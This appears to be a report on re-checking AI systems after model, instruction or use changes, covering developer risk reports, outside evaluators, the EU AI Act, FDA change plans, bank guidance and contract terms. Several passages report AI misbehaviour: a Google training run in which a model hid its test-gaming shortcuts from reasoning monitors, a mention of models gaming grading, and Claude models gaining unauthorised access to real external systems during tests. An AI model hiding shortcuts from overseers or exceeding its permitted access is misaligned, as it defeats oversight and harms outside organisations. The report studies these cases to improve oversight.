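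Anthropic's policy allows for this change. An early argument for safety may rely heavily on limits to what models can do, but Anthropic expects later arguments to include restrictions on AI's access, monitoring, and evidence that models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Jurkovic and colleagues' criticisms suggest that this further evidence was not yet strong enough in the summer. Capabilities have since risen. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, although it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The July finding therefore can't be assumed to apply to the newer models.

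### A training error at Google

Developers have to re-check their training methods as well as their finished models. People can read a model's written reasoning to look for shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in this reasoning.

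During training, the model wrote less about shortcuts but didn't take fewer. According to Google's more detailed account, which Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, about fourfold, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

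Google looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the run with the error. But that run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Other developers have made similar mistakes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading.

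After changing how it trains a model, a developer should check the result with a measure that the training didn't target. At Google, that meant examining the solutions as well as the reasoning. Developers should also run new tests on old models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for this didn't exist yet.

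A deployer can make the same mistake without training anything. Suppose the appliance seller's contractor keeps rewriting the assistant's instructions until a program that searches replies for the word "discount" finds nothing. The assistant may now be offering "goodwill credits" instead. The seller can find out by checking what customers paid.

### Models at work before release

A developer's staff usually use its strongest models before customers do, sometimes with access to valuable code and computing power. METR had examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. A safety review held only at launch would miss anything that went wrong during those weeks. The pause Anthropic announced in November covers general release, so it doesn't by itself limit what the company does with new models internally.

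Outside evaluators have begun to examine how developers use AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's risk reports must now cover some unreleased models, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

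Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers internal research. In October, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. A few weeks later, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was much higher. The two companies may differ, or the two assessments may measure different things.

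Testing an unreleased model can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

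Anthropic didn't find that case until August. It had first searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents on 30 July. While gathering records to share with METR, it discovered a set the search had missed that included the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

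Finding the known cases again shows that the method can work, but it's weaker evidence that the method would find cases that look different. Claude could also miss problems in Claude's behaviour because of shared blind spots. Preparing evidence for an outsider was useful too, since that is how Anthropic noticed the gap. A simpler check would have been to try to reach the internet from inside the simulation before the tests. The appliance seller should likewise confirm that cancelling an order in its copy of the order system doesn't affect the real order.

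### How independent the reviewers are

METR does much of the outside work on Anthropic's models, under terms that vary from one project to the next:

| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's rights | How Anthropic used them |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of tests before release, September and November | To review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
| Review of the misalignment argument, October | To veto publication or redact any part | It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its comments |
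| Assessment of research acceleration, November | To redact non-public information | It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

A conclusion can still be right when some of the evidence for it is redacted. In the November assessment, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, so readers at least know that something is missing. A company's right to veto publication is more troubling, even when the company doesn't use it, because readers wouldn't know about a review the company had blocked.

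In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

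Anthropic's policy sets stricter rules for formal reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, have family or romantic ties to its staff, or live with them. These rules would exclude the closest relationships that Gyges raises concerns about, but not friendships or a shared office. Anthropic says that since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer.

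METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which counts against the idea that it simply endorses what the company writes. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Unlike a bank supervisor, it has no legal authority, so it can criticise a decision to release a model but can't stop it.

### What a deployer can take from a published report

The appliance seller should first check which models a report covers and up to what date. Anthropic's August report describes the situation as of 15 July, so it can't cover a version the developer released in November or an unannounced update since then. If the seller rents a smaller model, the report may discuss it only briefly or not at all.

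Such a report can still help the seller decide what to test. If a developer discloses that a model has tried to game its grading, the seller has a reason to check the order system when the assistant says it has cancelled an order. If the report describes what the developer monitors and which safeguards exist only in the developer's own products, the seller can see what it has to provide itself. If part of the report is unclear or redacted, the seller can ask the developer whether that part affects customers like them.

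The seller can't treat a "low risk" rating as approval for its own use of the model. The rating covers catastrophes such as large-scale sabotage, and a model that poses little risk of those may still give a customer unsafe advice, such as to keep cooking on a cracked hob. Like a benchmark score, the rating doesn't cover anything the seller added to the model.

A report isn't a certification just because an outside evaluator took part. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days and used five tasks to study how the model might affect AI research. It didn't check whether Anthropic had complied with its thresholds or assess the model's alignment. None of the five tasks would have shown a seller whether the model could apply a returns policy.

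## What laws and standards require, and what organisations do

The appliance seller decided for itself which events would reopen its January approval. In some fields, laws, regulators or standards determine this, at least in part. Most of these rules call for a new check after a significant change, but they differ on which changes are significant and who does the checking. Some don't apply yet, and others don't cover generative AI.

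### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, and others are used for listed purposes such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Before putting such a system on the market or into use, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements.

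After a "substantial modification", an AI system counts as new and must go through that assessment again. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change qualifies if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect.

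Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, uses the system to assess employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as retraining the system on the past year's applications or lowering the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly changes the system's accuracy.

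That last case resembles the update the appliance seller's developer made in April, and it is unclear how the Act applies to it. The outcome depends partly on whether the provider planned for such an update in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. If writing "the underlying model may change" were enough, the rule would have little effect on model swaps. A better description would list the tests that every replacement must pass.

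Schnurr suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't qualify, as they have for medical software. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in what regulators decide. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes qualify. On 19 May, the European Commission had published draft guidelines on the related question of which systems count as high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

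A change can also create a risk without reopening any approval. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets looser alarm thresholds for patients whom the first rates as low-risk. The first system's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, as its plan allowed, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. But the second system's provider tested it with the old scores, so its alarms may now be less reliable even though it hasn't changed. Neither provider is likely to have made a substantial modification, so the hospital needs to test the two systems together.

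### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, set these dates:

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed purposes, such as hiring and education |
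| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, though most of its other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The standards are still late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

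Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This spares companies from reassessing every old product, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old system unchanged when a newer model would be safer. A system built on a rented model can't stay unchanged for long, because developers retire models after a year or so. The amended article doesn't specify whether replacing a retired model counts as a significant design change.

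### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

The European Commission's *Article 25*, part of an online edition of the Act, summarises three ways a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Changing a system's purpose may involve no technical change. Schnurr describes a company that rents a general chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the company would also become a provider if it rented the same system as an assistant for all its staff and someone in HR used it to compare candidates. If so, many employers would become providers without having decided to. An agent connected to a company's records might even start comparing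 candidates without anyone assigning it the task.

The appliance seller is already the provider of its assistant, because it put the assistant into service under its own name. The high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not answering questions about deliveries. If the sales department let the assistant judge which customers could afford to pay in instalments, the assistant would probably become high-risk, and from December 2027 the company would need a conformity assessment for it. This is a good reason to reopen the approval whenever the assistant is given a new use, even if the contractor hasn't changed any code.

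A different test applies to companies that alter a general-purpose model, for example by training it further. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification is large. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes a third of the computing power used to train the original, which few deployers would approach. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't establish who must ensure that a modified model below that threshold complies. It is possible that nobody would update the model's documentation. A deployer that trains a model further should therefore keep its own record of what it changed and how it tested the result.

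### Monitoring and serious incidents

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must also monitor it after release. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, partly from deployers, to check that it still meets the requirements. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider about serious incidents. The 2026 amendment dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

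A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports normally go to a national authority. Under the amendment, they go to the AI Office if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine or, with some exceptions, if the same company developed both the model and the system.

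The articles on monitoring and incidents are in a chapter whose general start date was August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

Incident reports wouldn't reveal a gradual decline. If a hiring tool began to overlook one good candidate in 20 instead of one in 50, each case might look too minor to report. The provider would find the change only by monitoring results over time.

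### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical-device law offers a way to update AI without a new application each time. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
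2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for two more brands of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of unseen scans from each new brand and does no worse on scans from the old brands. The manufacturer can release the new version without another application if it passes, but can't release it under the plan if it finds only 93%. The plan wouldn't cover using the software to look for tumours, because that would change the device's intended use.

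The AI Act has a similar exception. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in its first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before approving it, whereas under the AI Act providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk purposes. A provider could therefore write a plan that allows broad changes, and no outsider would examine it before release.

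These plans work best when the manufacturer controls the model. A manufacturer that rents its model can't describe the supplier's unannounced updates in advance, so it would need a fixed version, or the right to test each new version before patients depend on it.

The appliance seller could adopt the idea in a one-page plan. The contractor could correct the policy document or reword the assistant's instructions without asking anyone, as long as the assistant then passed every group of tests in the release gate. A new model, a new permission or a new group of users would need a decision from the person accountable for the assistant. Under this plan, the contractor alone couldn't have given the assistant permission to cancel orders as part of a repair.

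### Banks and federal agencies

Banks have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold in reserve, and their regulators expect them to check those models. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced guidance from 2011. Under the new text, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need forces a bank to start sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank should check whether changes in its products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable, and consider further analysis before using it for anything new.

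The guidance also covers models that banks buy. Even if a supplier does not reveal its code or data, the bank still has to understand how the model performs and check that it remains suitable.

The 2011 guidance expected banks to review each model at least once a year. The new text sets no interval, and the timing depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and other practical limits. This makes sense because a year is far too long to leave a hosted chatbot unreviewed and may be unnecessarily short for a stable formula. But a bank without a fixed date can more easily put off the review.

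All of this would suit a chatbot, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have very little advice on an assistant that its supplier could change at any time, though they have detailed advice on a credit model that they change once a year. For tools outside the guidance, the regulators say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an April bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, said that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

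The guidance is also much weaker than the FDA's rules. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank simply for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

US federal agencies have firmer duties. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it, with periodic human review, for problems arising from changes in the system, its data or the setting in which people use it. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet the requirements, unless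 the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

### Two management standards

Many organisations outside regulated fields follow one of two general standards. One is NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. It has four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility and sets policy (govern), describes the system and the people it affects (map), tests and tracks the risks (measure), and decides what to do about them (manage). Under the framework, organisations should plan how often to review their risks and should monitor systems after release, including any pre-trained models they rely on. The framework doesn't set a review interval or a pass mark.

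ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and impacts at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. It must also audit itself, have its managers review the results, and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

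The certificate applies to the management system, so it doesn't show that any particular AI system is accurate or safe. If the appliance seller's contractor holds one, an auditor has found that the contractor has a procedure for assessing changes, and has checked a sample of records to see whether staff follow it. The auditor probably didn't test the assistant by asking it about a cracked hob. Certificates usually last three years, with an audit each year, and the developer could replace the model several times between audits. The certificate may also cover only some of the contractor's work.

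A certificate is still modest evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for noticing changes. A buyer should ask which activities the certificate covers, and also ask for the latest test results for the version it will use. In the EU, the certificate doesn't carry the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

### Terms to put in a contract

Most of these rules assume that the organisation responsible for a system knows when the system changes. Under the Australian Government's guidance on informing deployers, developers should document their responsibilities to the organisations that build on their models, including the responsibility to provide information about risks, expected behaviour and changes. They should share test methods, results and known limitations as far as commercial secrecy and the law allow. Deployers should report faults, incidents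 and unexpected bias to developers, and their contracts should specify when a supplier has to update its information.

The guidance leaves the exact terms to the parties. For the appliance seller, reasonable ones might be:

| Subject | What the seller could ask for |
|---|---|
| Changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its hidden instructions or its filters, and immediate notice of urgent security fixes |
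| Fixed versions | The right to stay on a dated version, and a list of what the developer may still change around it |
| Retirement | Six months' notice, with the old and new versions both available for at least the last 60 days |
| Incidents | A report within three days of discovering a serious fault, in either direction, to a named contact |
| Test results | Results and known limitations for the exact version supplied |
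| Data | No training on the seller's test questions or its customers' messages |

Without the exception for security fixes, a developer would have to wait 30 days to release one, leaving its customers exposed. The list of permitted changes matters because a dated version of a model stays the same, but the servers or software that run it may not.

A small company probably can't persuade a frontier developer to rewrite its standard contract, but it can compare the terms developers already offer, such as Anthropic's 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It can also negotiate for its contractor to watch for the developer's announcements and pass them on within a day. If no supplier will promise notice of changes, the company has to rely more on its overnight tests.

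No contract covers everything: a promise to announce changes wouldn't have warned anyone about the faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in August 2025, because Anthropic didn't know about them at first. A duty to report incidents might have helped once Anthropic found out. The Australian guidance also advises organisations to keep another way of doing critical work in case an AI system fails. For the seller, that means having enough trained staff to answer customers.

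Part of this exchange will be compulsory for high-risk systems in the EU. Article 25 requires suppliers of many components, including models, to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. A company buying a hiring tool could reasonably ask for such terms now, since a three-year contract signed today would still be running when the rules begin to apply.

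### How many organisations use AI, and how many check it

Figures on adoption are easier to find than figures on testing. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily.

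The two totals measure different things. The Census figure counts businesses, most of which are small, while many employees work for large ones. Some employees may also use AI without their employer's knowledge, in which case the employer cannot re-evaluate it.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reports that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit has stayed at 37%. This may help explain why some companies spend little on checking their systems, but an AI assistant can harm a company's customers even if it has no effect on profit.

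None of these figures shows how many organisations test a new model before adopting it or would notice if it got worse. The closest evidence of actual behaviour is Kim's search of GitHub, which found that most replacements of retired models came late and few of the programmers' notes mentioned tests. But public code includes many hobby projects, so companies with paying customers may test much more often.

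Policies are a poor substitute for such evidence. UK Government Communications gives the example of an imaginary manager whose organisation requires managers to check an AI tool's scores before they shortlist job applicants. She reads each score and the reason for it, finds them all plausible and changes nothing. Her organisation could truthfully report that a person reviews every decision, even if the tool has a bias that nobody has noticed.

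Researchers could learn more by asking organisations for records than by asking about policies. They could ask which model version an organisation last tested, when, on how many cases, and what it did about the failures. Organisations that follow the Australian guidance should have most of this information, because the guidance asks them to keep a register of each system's updates, acceptance criteria, test results and review dates. Researchers could then compare the date of each model change with the date of the next test.

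In June, the appliance seller would have done well in a survey about policy, because its written procedure still called for two daily readers. But a request for records would have shown that nobody had tested the assistant since January.
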